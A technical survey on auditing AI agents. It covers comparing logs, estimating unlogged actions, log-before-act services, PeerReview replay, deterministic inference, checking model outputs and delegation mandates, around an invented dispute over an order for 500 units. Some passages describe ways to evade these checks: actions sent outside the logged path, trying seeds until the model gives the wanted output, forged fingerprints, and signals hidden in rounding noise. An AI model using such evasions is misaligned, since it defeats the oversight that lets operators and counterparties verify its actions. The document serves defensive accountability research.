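Zhao and colleagues propose comparing an agent's log with an independent record in both directions. An entry found only in the agent's log may describe something that never happened, while one found only in the independent record may be an action the agent's log left out. In their invented example, a signed and hash-chained log passes verification and lists three emails, but the mail gateway recorded four. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. Zhao and colleagues don't choose among these explanations until another record shows who sent the email.

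For the disputed order, suppose the ordering agent told the planning agent that it was about to buy 500 units, and the planning agent sent its correction before the order went out. The three companies' logs look like this:

| Time | Message | Firm's log | Purchasing service's log | Supplier's log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Instruction to buy 50 units | Sent | Received | Not involved |
| 10:03 | Plan to buy 500 units | Received | Sent | Not involved |
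| 10:04 | Correction: "50, not 500" | Sent | No entry | Not involved |
| 10:06 | Order for 500 units | Not involved | Sent | Received |

The service and the supplier agree about the order, so neither can easily claim that it was for 50. The firm and the service disagree about the correction. The firm may have invented the entry afterward, the message may have been lost, or the service may have left it out of its log. If the firm lodged a commitment covering the entry with an outside party at 10:05, it didn't invent the entry after seeing the order. But the commitment can't show that the message arrived. The firm would need something like the signed acknowledgment that recipients return in PeerReview, an older auditing system, to show that.

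Comparing two parties' logs requires matching the right entries. Two orders for 50 units of the same part on the same day look alike, so every message needs an identifier that appears in both logs. The parties could also agree to leave out the same order, and no counterparty keeps a second record of actions inside the operator's own system. A phone call from an engineer to the supplier would appear in none of the three logs, which limits how much blame anyone can assign from them.

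### How much today's logs miss

Nobody seems to have published figures on the share of actions that commercial agent products record. Nian and colleagues propose two measures that could be used for this. The action coverage rate measures whether actions that matter under a policy appear in the record, and record fidelity measures whether the record has enough detail to reconstruct them. A log entry that reads "order sent" without the quantity does well on coverage and badly on fidelity. Nian and colleagues say that many existing agent systems have this problem.

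Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, borrows capture-recapture, a method biologists use to count animals that they can't all catch. Suppose a gateway's log contains 40 orders, a separate record of deliveries contains 30, and 24 orders appear in both. The gateway's log therefore caught 24 of the 30 delivered orders, or 80 percent. If it also caught 80 percent of all orders, there were 50 in total:

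40 × 30 / 24 = 50

The two records together contain 46 different orders, so about four are in neither. The calculation assumes that an order missing from one record is no more likely than any other to be missing from the second.

To test the method under realistic conditions, Theodoro replayed recorded agent sessions and repeatedly killed and restarted the programs that carried the logs. The logging software ran with its default settings and lost entries on its own. Two kinds of log, combined with a record of what had changed by the end of the session, gave a 95 percent interval that contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 runs. Theodoro excluded another 23 runs for integrity problems. Counting those as failures lowers the success rate to 89.7 percent, just under the study's target of 90. Without the record of the final state, the method succeeded in only 10 of the 277 runs, presumably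 because both logs lost the same actions when they failed together.

Theodoro also simulated different kinds of loss and compared the estimate with a sequence counter at the gateway. The percentages show how often each method's interval contained the true number:

| Kind of loss | Counter | Estimate from three logs |
|---|---|---|
| Entries lost one at a time | 94% | 95% |
| A fifth more loss among actions that leave no trace in the final state | 95% | 25% |
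| Blocks of 12 actions lost together | 0% | 57% |
| All three logs of a session share one loss rate | 48% | 19% |
| One action in twenty bypasses the gateway | 0.2% | 93% |

The counter works better when it covers every action and losses are independent, while the estimate is better at handling actions that bypass the gateway. Neither is reliable when a whole session is badly recorded, and the estimate can fail without any warning in its output. Even a good estimate gives only the rough number of missing orders. The firm can't use it to find out which orders are missing or whether the service received the correction.

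### Refusing unlogged actions

A stricter approach is to make the action depend on the record. The supplier could accept orders from agents only with proof of logging:

1. The ordering agent prepares the order for 500 units and gives it a unique order number.
2. Its recorder sends a hash of the order to a log run by an independent company.
3. The log adds the hash and returns a signed inclusion proof.
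4. The ordering agent sends the order and the proof to the supplier's agent.
5. The supplier's agent hashes the order and checks the proof. It also checks that it hasn't already accepted an order with this number. If any check fails, it refuses the order.

If the supplier follows the rule, every order it accepts has an entry in the log. The order number stops the ordering agent from using one proof for two identical orders. The supplier would have good reason to insist on the proof if the firm told its suppliers that it wouldn't pay for orders without one.

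The rule wouldn't have prevented the mistake, because an order for 500 units gets a proof as easily as one for 50. It also wouldn't ensure that the purchasing service logged the correction, which the service might have a reason to omit. The planning agent could demand proof that the service had logged the correction and, if none arrived within a minute, contact the supplier directly.

An operator can apply the same rule inside its own system. Shaw tested Oathpost, a service that allows or denies each of an agent's tool calls. Oathpost writes each decision to a hash chain in a database before it answers, and returns an error if it can't write the entry. Shaw tried 13 kinds of fault, including crashes, network failures and full storage, and compared the chain with the clients' own lists of their requests and the answers they received. In 70 runs with 155,946 requests, every decision that reached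 a client had exactly one entry in the chain.

Shaw then changed a database setting so that the database confirmed each entry before saving it to disk. In five runs, crashes erased seven decisions that clients had already received. Every chain still passed verification, so the test needed the clients' list to detect the losses.

The records can also include actions that never happened. Oathpost recorded decisions for 287 requests that got no answer. For another 4,548 requests, the answer arrived after the client's two-second deadline, when a cautious client would already have refused the call. An entry showing that an order for 500 units was allowed therefore doesn't prove that the order went out. The firm would need the supplier's record to prove that.

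The operator must also decide what happens when the log is unavailable. Oathpost can refuse the call, or let it run and leave a marker showing that it ran without a decision. By default it lets the call run, so an operator who wants calls refused must change the setting. An order for 20,000 euros should wait until the log is working again, while a price request could go ahead with a marker.

Recording first slows the system down, but not enough to matter for purchasing. On a laptop, Oathpost handled a median of 58.5 decisions a second for one customer and answered 99 percent of them within half a second. Shaw also assumes that the operator is honest and that every call passes through the service, which is a more serious limitation. The supplier can't assume either of these things about the purchasing service, so it would still want proof from an independent log.

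### Official guidance

In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from NIST's cybersecurity center, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how agents can log what they do and intend in a "tamper-proof" form that others can verify. The question is open for public comment and imposes no requirements. It is worded as if agents keep their own logs, but it doesn't mention that they might tamper with them. Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, reports more than 600 formal responses. According to the project page, NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the center has published a summary of the comments and is still accepting feedback.

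The planned project focuses on agents inside an enterprise, where the enterprise can see and control more of what they do. It leaves external agents from untrusted sources for later, so it probably would not cover the supplier's agent.

The NIST blog post *Back to the Future* warns that running an agent under a user's own account undermines non-repudiation. If the planning agent used the employee's account, the firm's log would show the employee giving the instruction. The post recommends giving each agent its own identifier and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates it. Separate identifiers would also help an auditor tell whether an agent or a person sent an extra email or order.

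Under guidance from an international meeting on AI safety in Singapore in May 2026, developers should build logs that capture tool calls, their results and the agent's reasoning, and the organizations that deploy agents should protect those logs against tampering. Whoever operates the orchestration layer, the software that assigns work to the agents, is responsible for keeping the logs coherent across agents and organizations.

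This division is clear when one company runs that layer for every agent involved. In the running example, though, the firm's planning agent assigned the purchase, the purchasing service ran the ordering agent, and the supplier had its own agent. The three companies would have to agree in advance which identifiers to put on their messages and who would compare the logs.

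## Exposing a faulty party by auditing its log

Even if the purchasing service's log is intact and complete, an auditor still has to check whether the service's agent behaved as it should. The auditor can run a trusted copy of the agent's program on the logged inputs and compare the results with the logged outputs. Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007) built a general auditing system, *PeerReview*, on this idea. It works for any network of computers, or nodes, whose programs are deterministic, meaning that the same starting state and inputs always produce the same outputs.

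Their toy example is a server with 10 units of storage to lend. A client asks for some units, the server grants the request if it has enough left, and the client later releases them. Suppose the server grants 8 units to one client and, before getting them back, grants 5 to another, so it has lent 13 units out of 10. Neither client can see anything wrong, because each asked for a reasonable amount and got it. The fault appears only when someone compares the two grants. The server can try to prevent that comparison by keeping a separate log for each client, each of which looks correct on its own.

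### How PeerReview works

Each node keeps a hash chain. Entry k has a sequence number s_k, a type t_k (such as "sent" or "received") and some content c_k, and its hash is

h_k = H(h_{k-1} || s_k || t_k || H(c_k))

The node signs s_k and h_k together. Haeberlen and colleagues call the result an authenticator, and it commits the node to its log up to entry k. Every node also has a set of witnesses, which in PeerReview check the node's commitments and replay its program. Business partners can witness one another's nodes, so the firm and the supplier could be witnesses for the purchasing service.

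Suppose the three companies had used PeerReview, and the ordering agent was a simple deterministic program that should copy the quantity from its instruction into its order. The audit would go like this:

1. The planning agent's node logs the instruction to buy 50 units and sends it with an authenticator. The service's node checks the authenticator, logs the message as received, and returns an acknowledgment with an authenticator of its own. Each side now has signed evidence that the other logged the message. The order for 500 units goes to the supplier in the same way.
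2. The firm and the supplier forward the service's authenticators to its witnesses. A witness picks the ones with the lowest and highest sequence numbers and asks the service for all the entries between them. These must form a single chain that contains the hashes in all the other authenticators. If the service kept one log for the firm and another for the supplier, it can't produce such a chain.
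3. The witness starts a trusted copy of the service's program, the reference implementation, from a saved snapshot of its state. It feeds in the logged inputs and compares the outputs. The reference implementation orders 50 units, but the log contains an order for 500.
4. The witness keeps the log entries and the authenticator as evidence. Other nodes regularly collect such evidence and can repeat the check themselves, so they don't have to trust the witness.

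The witness also looks through the service's log for authenticators from other nodes and sends them to those nodes' witnesses. Otherwise a node could protect a dishonest partner by not reporting the partner's messages.

A node may refuse to cooperate. If the service won't hand over its log, a witness can challenge it with two authenticators, which prove that the entries between them must exist. If the service doesn't acknowledge a message, the sender can pass the message to the witnesses, who forward it to the service as a challenge.

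This would have helped with the planning agent's correction, "50, not 500". If the service received it and withheld the acknowledgment, the firm could send it again through the witnesses, and the service would have to log it or remain under suspicion. But the service could still log the correction after the order and blame the network for the delay. (Protocols for the fair exchange of receipts deal with withheld acknowledgments more directly.)

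### What PeerReview guarantees

In PeerReview, a node exposes another node when it has proof of misbehavior that any third party can check. It suspects a node that has failed to acknowledge a message or answer a challenge. Exposure is permanent, but suspicion ends once the suspected node responds.

The guarantees use two further terms. A node is detectably faulty if it breaks the protocol in a way that affects a correct node, directly or through a series of messages. It is detectably ignorant if it never acknowledges a message that a correct node sent it. Haeberlen and colleagues then guarantee the following:

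- Detection, which they call completeness: every correct node eventually suspects each detectably ignorant node, and does so forever. If a node is detectably faulty because of a message m, every correct node eventually exposes or forever suspects some faulty accomplice of that node. An accomplice is a node that sends messages caused by m.
- Accuracy: no correct node suspects another correct node forever, and no correct node ever exposes another correct node.

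Detection requires that each node and its witnesses include at least one correct node. Both guarantees also assume that nobody can forge signatures and that messages eventually arrive if the sender keeps trying. The detection guarantee is only that the audit will catch at least one faulty accomplice. In a chain of agents, this might be a dishonest agent that passed on the effects of a bad message, while the agent that first sent it escapes detection.

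The system cannot detect when a node misreports inputs from outside the network, as when a weather station reports a light breeze as a gale. If an engineer at the purchasing service typed in a request for 500 units, the log would contain that input, and replay would confirm that the program handled it correctly.

PeerReview also can't detect a fault that no correct node observes. If a client breaks the rules and a dishonest server hides the client's messages, the other nodes may see only correct behavior. For this reason, Haeberlen and colleagues consider such faults unimportant in practice. Their argument is less reassuring when the purchasing service and the supplier could privately agree to overcharge the firm.

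Finally, a node may follow the protocol's rules while defeating its purpose. If a shared storage system lets users choose how much space to contribute, and zero is a valid choice, an audit can't expose people who contribute nothing. Likewise, an order for 20,000 euros breaks no rule if the ordering agent's program contains no spending limit.

### How many witnesses, and at what cost

If up to a fraction φ of N nodes may be faulty, catching every detectable fault with certainty requires φN witnesses per node, because a node and its witnesses together then outnumber the faulty nodes. With 1,000 nodes, of which up to a fifth may be faulty, each node needs 200 witnesses.

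Far fewer are enough if the participants accept a small probability P_f that some node has only faulty witnesses. The number for each node, rounded up, is then

ψ = ln(1 − (1 − P_f)^(1/N)) / ln φ

If P_f is one in a million, the expression inside the first logarithm is about one in a billion. The formula then gives −20.7 / −1.61, or 12.9, so each node needs 13 witnesses. As a check, the probability that 13 randomly chosen witnesses are all faulty is 0.2^13, or about 0.8 in a billion. Over 1,000 nodes, that adds up to slightly less than one in a million.

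The three companies in the purchasing dispute can't rely on this arithmetic because they have few possible witnesses, all with something at stake. They would do better to appoint an independent witness.

Haeberlen and colleagues tested PeerReview on a file server, a video distribution network and a peer-to-peer email system. In one test, three email nodes tried to censor a message by denying that it existed, and the system exposed them after their first false reply. The main costs were as follows:

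| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Delay for signatures, per request and reply | About 1.5 milliseconds |
| File server capacity with two witnesses per server | About a third of normal |
| Email traffic per node with five witnesses | 80.5 kilobits a second, up from 18.0 |
| Growth of an email node's log | 14.4 MB an hour |
| Estimated size limit of the email network, with certain detection | About 130 nodes |
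| Estimated size with a one-in-a-million chance of missing a fault | Over 10,000 nodes |

The file servers lost capacity because each one also had to replay the work of two others. When requests came in bursts, the servers could postpone the audits and run at almost full speed. None of this overhead would matter much to a purchasing agent that sends a few messages a minute.

### Replaying a whole machine

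To use PeerReview, developers have to adapt a program so that it replays exactly, which is impractical for a large application without its source code. *Accountable Virtual Machines* (Haeberlen, Aditya and colleagues, 2010) avoids this by running unmodified software inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer. A monitor outside the virtual machine keeps a PeerReview-style log of network messages and records everything else that could change the run, such as the exact moment of each hardware interrupt. The auditor loads the same software into another virtual machine and replays the log. The audited machine passes if the replay produces the same network messages.

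The auditor doesn't have to trust the monitor, even though the operator controls it. If the operator edits the log, it no longer matches the signed commitments that others hold. If the operator changes the software but not the log, the log contains messages that the genuine software could not have sent, so the replay fails.

Haeberlen and colleagues tested the system on cheating in Counterstrike, an online shooting game. They examined 26 cheats from internet forums and concluded that an audit would detect all of them, because a player had to install each one inside the virtual machine. Cheaters could in principle redesign 22 of them to avoid detection. For example, a program that aims the player's gun could run outside the virtual machine and feed in fake mouse movements. An audit would detect the other four however they were built. One of these gives a player unlimited ammunition, and no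 genuine copy of the game lets a player fire more shots than they have.

The experiments ran four of the 26 cheats. The audits caught the cheater each time and cleared the honest players. The game's frame rate fell by 13 percent, from 158 to 137 frames a second, mostly because of the recording needed for replay. The compressed log grew by 148 MB an hour. Replaying one log of 1,987 seconds of play took 1,977 seconds, so a full audit takes about as long as the game.

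Auditors can save time by replaying only some of the segments between saved snapshots. But a fault in an unchecked segment may permanently change the machine's state, and later segments will then look correct. For an agent that places a few large orders, it would make sense to check every segment that contains an order and a sample of the rest.

The method also cannot detect bugs in the reference software, because they occur again during replay and the machine passes the audit.

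### Random choices

Replay is harder when a program makes random choices. PeerReview saves the seed, the starting value from which the program computes its random numbers, so that the replay can use the same numbers. But an auditor who knows the seed can predict the program's future choices. *CSAR*, by Backes, Druschel and colleagues, describes a server that bills customers by picking stored files at random and charging their owners. A customer who knows the seed can remove a file just before the server picks it. The server could choose a new seed after each audit, but then it could choose one that produces the results it wants.

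In CSAR, the server and its witnesses set the first value, s_0, by a joint coin toss that no single party can control. In simplified form, the server then computes

s_i = f⁻¹(s_{i-1}) and r_i = H(s_i)

where r_i is the random number that the program uses. Anyone can compute f, but only the server has the secret key needed to reverse it. An auditor who receives s_i can check that f(s_i) equals s_{i-1}, but can't work out s_{i+1}.

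When the server computed numbers in blocks of 100, it took 19 microseconds to generate each one, and the auditor took 6.1 microseconds to check it. In a test of the billing server, the log grew by only 0.3 percent. One weakness is that a dishonest server can still calculate its own future numbers and plan around them.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and this randomness also comes from a seed. If the purchasing service could pick the seed freely, it could try different seeds until the model proposed the order the service wanted, then log only that run. Fixing the seed in advance with the firm, as in CSAR, would make this much harder.

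### Replaying an agent from recorded replies

Developers can make an agent's ordinary code deterministic, but its language model may still answer the same request differently each time. The usual solution is to record the model's replies and reuse them during replay. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a system that stores each reply under a hash of the whole request, including the model's name and the available tools. The system also has a strict mode, in which replay fails if the code depends on something outside the record, such as the current time.

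*Repair or Resample?* (2026) gives four conditions for this kind of replay. The task, code and settings must stay the same. The code must behave deterministically between calls to the model, though the model doesn't have to be deterministic. The record must contain every model reply, tool result, outside input and scheduling decision that affects the agent's state. Before reusing a reply, the replay software must check that it belongs to the same request at the same point in the run.

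*Proof of Execution* (2026) adds that such a replay shows only internal consistency under the recorded conditions. For instance, if the supplier has changed its price since the order, the replay will still use the old quote.

Suppose the service's log contains a model reply that proposes buying 500 units. Replay can show that the agent's code correctly turned the reply into an order, but not that the model wrote the reply, because the service could have made it up. To check that, the firm would need a copy signed by the model's provider, or somebody would have to run the model again.

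Running the agent again and comparing the outcome is a poor test for falsification. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) describes repeated runs of agents on 50 compliance cases. An agent using Qwen, an open model, made the same decision and called the same tools in the same order every time. With Anthropic's Sonnet, the decision stayed the same in 41 cases and the order of tool calls in 22. With OpenAI's GPT-OSS, the tool calls matched in 46 cases and the decision in 43. If a second run of the ordering agent produced an order for 50 units, the difference wouldn't by itself prove that the service had falsified the first.

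### Why the same model gives different answers

Part of the variation comes from rounding. Computers round after each addition, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, a machine that keeps only three significant digits would round 1,004 down to 1,000, so adding 4 to 1,000 twice would still give 1,000. If it added the two 4s first, it would get 1,008 and round that up to 1,010.

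Graphics processors (GPUs), which run most large models, split long sums into parts. How they split a sum depends on the type of GPU, the software, and the batch size, which is the number of requests the server processes together. Willison (2025) quotes a study by Thinking Machines Lab that concludes that changing batch sizes are the main reason hosted models give varying answers. A customer's result can therefore depend on how busy the server is.

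These tiny differences matter when two possible next tokens (words or pieces of words) have almost the same score. The model may then choose a different token, which affects everything it writes afterwards. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a model answered one prompt 1,000 times and produced 80 different answers. The server was set to always pick the highest-scoring token, so random sampling played no part.

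*Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) reports tests of a small Qwen model on competition math problems, using twelve combinations of batch size and number of GPUs. On one set of problems, every combination gave a different output. Making the calculations independent of batch size reduced the average number of different outputs to 7.87, and also making them independent of the number of GPUs reduced it to one.

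### Making a run repeatable

One remedy is to have the GPU add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a serving program with this option. Using it can slow down every request on a shared server. In a test reported in *LLM-42* (2026), only one of eleven simultaneous requests needed a repeatable answer, but all of them had to use the slower calculations, and the server's total output fell by 56 percent.

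Newer systems try to reduce this overhead. *CoRun* (2026) argues that repeatability does not require full independence from batch size, and uses padding and scheduling instead. *BlockLock* (2026) also fixes the shape of each batch. It guarantees identical results only for one fixed combination of hardware, software and settings, so an auditor would need the same setup.

*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) presents ReproFuse, a system designed to make different GPUs produce the same results. It fixes the order of every sum in a model's linear layers, which do most of the calculation. In seven test cases, three generations of NVIDIA GPUs gave results identical to the last bit. With LayerCast, the leading earlier method, the results from all three never matched, though the differences were usually too small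 to change a token. ReproFuse was also 1.17 to 3.1 times faster. But it doesn't cover the rest of the model, where differences could still arise.

Cooper and colleagues also found that a date automatically added to a prompt can mislead auditors. One model's software inserted the current date, so when they ran tests over two days, up to 37.6 percent of prompts gave different outputs on different GPUs, even in comparisons that otherwise showed no difference. A log for replay therefore has to contain the exact text that reached the model, including anything the software added.

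Another approach replaces rounded decimals with whole numbers, whose sums don't depend on order. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) describes a system that checks whether repeated runs match and computes a hash of the output. But the integer version only approximates the original model, so an auditor can't use it to reproduce the original's runs exactly.

The most convenient way to keep records may be to leave the model's software unchanged and log the conditions of each run. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that widely used software gave identical results when the GPU type, software versions, number format, division of work between GPUs and batch size were the same. The exceptions were a few calculations in which parts of a sum could arrive in an unpredictable order. Of these conditions,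 only the batch size changes while the server is running, so the operator needs to record only one extra number for each step of the model.

Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces the arithmetic of several NVIDIA GPUs on an ordinary processor, so an auditor wouldn't need the same GPUs. Most of the tests covered single blocks of a small model, and one covered a full pass through it. The work is meant for checking compliance with international agreements on AI, where a cheater might hide messages or extra computation behind apparent rounding noise. If the purchasing service logged these conditions along with the full prompt and the seed, an auditor with the model could check whether the model produced "500 units".

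### Checking within a tolerance

When an exact match isn't possible, an auditor can check whether the differences are small enough to be rounding noise. Karvonen and colleagues do this with a method called Token-DiFR:

1. The auditor runs the claimed model over the prompt and the recorded reply, and gets a score ℓ_i for each possible token i at each position. Because the model reads the recorded tokens, an early difference doesn't change the rest of the text.
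2. The auditor uses the operator's seed to generate the same random numbers g_i as in the original run. T is the temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness affects the choice. The final scores are z_i = ℓ_i + T · g_i.
3. The auditor subtracts the recorded token's final score from the highest final score. The result is zero if the model would have chosen the recorded token, and larger the less plausible that token is.

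More than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly. With 300 tokens, the method could tell almost perfectly whether a provider had secretly used a model compressed to 4-bit numbers. Subtler changes took thousands of tokens to detect. The standard version of the test couldn't reliably detect a temperature change from 1.0 to 1.1 for one model when the honest runs came from different types of GPU.

In the purchasing dispute, the logged quantity would look suspicious if the auditor's model gave "50" a much higher probability than the recorded "500". But Karvonen and colleagues average over many tokens because a single one usually provides too little evidence. Their method is therefore better at showing that the service generally ran the model it claimed to than at settling who wrote one number.

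They also tested short fingerprints of the model's internal calculations, which the provider saves during the run. These reveal 4-bit compression from two tokens and don't require a shared seed. The fingerprints are much less useful against forgery, because a dishonest provider can write any text, such as a false order for 500 units, run the genuine model over it, and save fingerprints that match perfectly.

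### Who could re-run a closed model

All these re-runs require the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its behavior. Anyone with suitable hardware can re-run an open model, whose weights are public. If the purchasing service used a closed model, only the provider and anyone it gave access could re-run it. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their methods let a provider check its own traffic but don't let outsiders check a closed model.

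An arbitrator would then depend on the provider, which has a stake in the result if its model may have added the extra zero. The provider would also have to keep the exact model version the service used, perhaps for years. The parties could agree in advance that the provider will keep old versions and let an independent auditor run them.

A cryptographic proof could spare the auditor from re-running the model. The provider would publish a commitment to the model's weights and later prove that those weights, with a given prompt and seed, produce the recorded reply. *Sable* (2026) describes such a proof for exact results. Its verifier recomputes the random values used for sampling and rejects a proof made with different weights.

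These proofs have been very slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite an earlier system that took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights, and a model normally makes one pass for each token it writes. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reduces the work by proving only a sample of the layers, for models with up to 70 billion weights. The paper warns that its proofs concern a standardized replay and are not evidence that an earlier run on ordinary software took place. A provider could prove that its model answers a prompt with "500 units", but the firm would still need signed, timestamped records to show that the service received that answer before placing the order.

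Even a perfect re-run may not expose the mistake as a fault. If the model turned 50 into 500, the replay will do the same and the service will pass, just as a virtual machine passes when its reference software has a bug. The auditors need a separate rule for correct behavior, such as "the quantity ordered must equal the quantity in the latest instruction". In their work on PeerReview, Haeberlen and colleagues suggest checking logs directly against formal rules where these exist. A short program could check the service's log against the quantity rule without running the model.

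Instructions such as "buy enough parts for next month" are harder to turn into a rule, so somebody has to judge whether buying 500 units was a reasonable interpretation. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) proposes having another language model do some of the review of trading agents, since people can't read every decision. Ordinary software would still do the replay and compare the agent's records with those of brokers. The reviewing model would have read-only access to the records, and would reconstruct timelines and draft findings. It would come from a different model family, because an auditor built on the same model might share the agent's blind spots.

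## Records of delegated authority

Replaying the ordering agent may show that it followed its instructions exactly, but not that the instructions came from someone entitled to spend the firm's money. To show that, the agent needs a mandate, which is a statement, signed by its principal, of what it may do, within what limits and until when. The principal is the person, organization or other agent that the agent acts for. When an agent passes some of its authority to another agent, the mandates form a delegation chain.

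A delegation chain must establish who acts for whom and limit how much authority each agent receives, two functions that *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) treats separately. A log showing that the employee signed in this morning does not establish that the ordering agent acts for the employee or limit the agent's authority.

### The purchase as a chain of mandates

For the disputed purchase, the chain might look like this, with the order at the end:

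| | Employee's mandate | Planning agent's mandate | Disputed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signer | Employee | Planning agent | Ordering agent |
| Who may use it | Holder of the planning agent's key | Holder of the ordering agent's key | |
| Purpose | Parts for the factory | 50 units of one part | 500 units of that part |
| Amount | 10,000 euros in total | 2,000 euros | 20,000 euros |
| Time | Valid until Friday evening | Valid until noon today | Sent at 10:06 today |
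| Further delegation | One more agent | None | |
| Link | | Hash of the employee's mandate | Hash of the planning agent's mandate |

The second mandate allows less than the first in every respect, which security engineers call attenuation. The ordering agent sends both mandates with its order, and the supplier's software makes six checks:

1. It checks the signatures. The key listed in the first mandate must have signed the second, and the key listed in the second must have signed the order.
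2. It recomputes the hashes, in case somebody has attached the second mandate to a different first one.
3. It compares the expiry times with the current time.
4. It asks the firm whether it has revoked either mandate.
5. It compares the two mandates field by field. The second must not allow more money, more time or a wider purpose than the first.
6. It compares the order with both mandates.

The disputed order passes the first five checks and fails the last. If the planning agent had added the extra zero by signing a mandate for 500 units and 20,000 euros, the chain would have failed the fifth check. The mandates would therefore help an arbitrator tell these two explanations apart, even if the supplier had never looked at them.

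The employee's signature doesn't show that the firm lets this employee buy parts, so the firm has to confirm that separately. A single supplier also can't enforce a limit on total spending, because the ordering agent could send the same 2,000-euro order to five suppliers and each would find it valid. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes to solve both problems by having the organization keep a versioned record of what its employees and agents may do, which its system checks at every transaction. The system then reserves the amount against the remaining limit before it issues a credential that works only once.

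### OAuth tokens and the actors they list

Many online services already pass authority around with OAuth 2.0, a protocol that lets a user give one service limited access to another. An authorization server issues a signed token, and the service presents it with each request. In Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, the standard for chains of services, each service can swap the token it received for a new one to call the next. The token behind the disputed order might contain:

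```
{"sub": "employee",
 "act": {"sub": "ordering-agent",
         "act": {"sub": "planning-agent"}}}
```

The outer "sub" is the person whose authority is in use, the outer "act" is the agent acting now, and the inner "act" is the agent before it. The authorization server signs these entries, but neither that person nor the agents sign anything, so the record is only the server's statement about the chain. It is weak evidence about the earlier agents, because the nested entries are only informational, as an April draft from the IETF (2026) points out.

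The token may also leave out the limits. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that an ordinary OAuth permission such as "files.read" doesn't cover the purpose of the task or the permitted recipients. With an extension called Rich Authorization Requests, a token could include details of a specific transaction, such as the quantity and price.

The OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange standard has no common rules for extending and checking a chain of actors over several exchanges. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes six sets of rules, one for each combination of two kinds of evidence and three degrees of disclosure. In the "declared" kind, the authorization server vouches for the chain. In the "verified" kind, each agent also signs a proof of its own step, and a cumulative commitment links the steps.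 A token of either kind can disclose the whole chain, part of it or only the current agent.

The choice between a declared chain and a verified one would matter here because the purchasing service might run the server that issues the last token. A declared chain would then be the service's own account of who had instructed it. A verified chain would include a proof from the planning agent, if somebody kept it. Both kinds show only the path of delegation, which could be the same for an order of 500 units as for one of 50.

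*OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to represent actors across different types of token. A companion IETF draft, *OAuth Actor Receipts* (2026), covers the history of earlier delegation steps, which the main proposal leaves out. This work is unfinished, and the main draft expires on December 17, 2026, unless renewed.

### Tokens that the holder can narrow

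With OAuth, an agent normally has to go back to a server for a narrower token. Macaroons, which researchers at Google and elsewhere introduced in 2014, let the agent narrow the token itself. In simplified form, the firm starts with a secret key K and computes

S_1 = MAC(K, "parts, up to 10,000 euros, until Friday")

The planning agent adds its own limits:

S_2 = MAC(S_1, "50 units of one part, up to 2,000 euros, until noon")

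It gives the ordering agent both texts and S_2, but keeps S_1. The ordering agent can add further limits but can't remove the second one, because it can't compute S_1 from S_2. The firm can check the token by recomputing S_1 and S_2 from K.

A token checked with a shared key controls access well but makes poor evidence, because anyone who can check it could also have forged it. The token also doesn't show who added a limit.

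Biscuit tokens use public-key signatures instead. The supplier can check one without contacting the firm, and can evaluate the limits automatically because they are rules in a small logic language. Each added block can only narrow what the earlier blocks allow. But the holder normally signs a new block with a temporary key that came with the token, so an arbitrator could see that somebody had cut the quantity to 50, but not who. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* reviews a newer design, the Human Delegation Provenance protocol, which solves this problem by having each agent sign its own step in an append-only chain.

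### Statements signed by the delegating person

The web standards body W3C has a general format for signed claims called verifiable credentials. The issuer could be a company confirming that someone works there, or an employee delegating a task. Each delegation in a chain can be a separate credential signed by whoever passes on the authority. These credentials are strong evidence of the delegations and don't depend on one central provider. The holder can also reveal only some of the claims. The weakness in practice is that companies must agree on which issuers to trust, what the claims mean and how to learn that an issuer has withdrawn a credential.

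South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, build on OpenID Connect, the widely used login system based on OAuth. Their design has three tokens:

- The user's ID token, which the login provider signs, identifies the employee.
- The agent-ID token describes the planning agent, including its identifier and perhaps its known limitations.
- The delegation token, which the employee signs, refers to the other two and contains the agent's permissions, with an expiry time or an address for checking revocation.

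The delegation token is better evidence than a token that only the server signs, because the employee signs it. However, the token has to come from a person, so the planning agent can't issue one to the ordering agent. Either the employee would have to sign a second token for that step, or the design would need an extension.

South and colleagues also conclude that natural language is too ambiguous to enforce limits by itself, so they suggest that a language model translate the user's words into formal rules, which the user then reviews. It would be sensible to keep both versions as evidence. If the employee wrote "enough parts for next month" and approved a rule allowing 500 units, the order would be within the mandate whatever the employee had in mind.

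### Mandates for agent payments

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group best known for login standards, whose working groups are still standardizing it. The current version, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, separates authority to buy from authority to pay. The merchant receives a checkout mandate covering the goods, while the payment companies receive a payment mandate covering the money.

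If the employee isn't going to be present for the purchase, it works like this:

1. On a screen that runs ordinary code instead of a language model, the employee approves two "open" mandates. One might allow 50 units of a part from a list of suppliers, and the other a payment of up to 10,000 euros. Both contain the agent's public key.
2. The agent chooses the goods, and the supplier signs the resulting basket with its prices.
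3. The agent signs two "closed" mandates for this purchase. Each contains a hash of the supplier's signed basket.
4. The supplier compares the basket with the limits in the checkout mandate. The company holding the employee's payment details does the same for the payment mandate.
5. The supplier and the payment processor return signed receipts, whether they accept or refuse.

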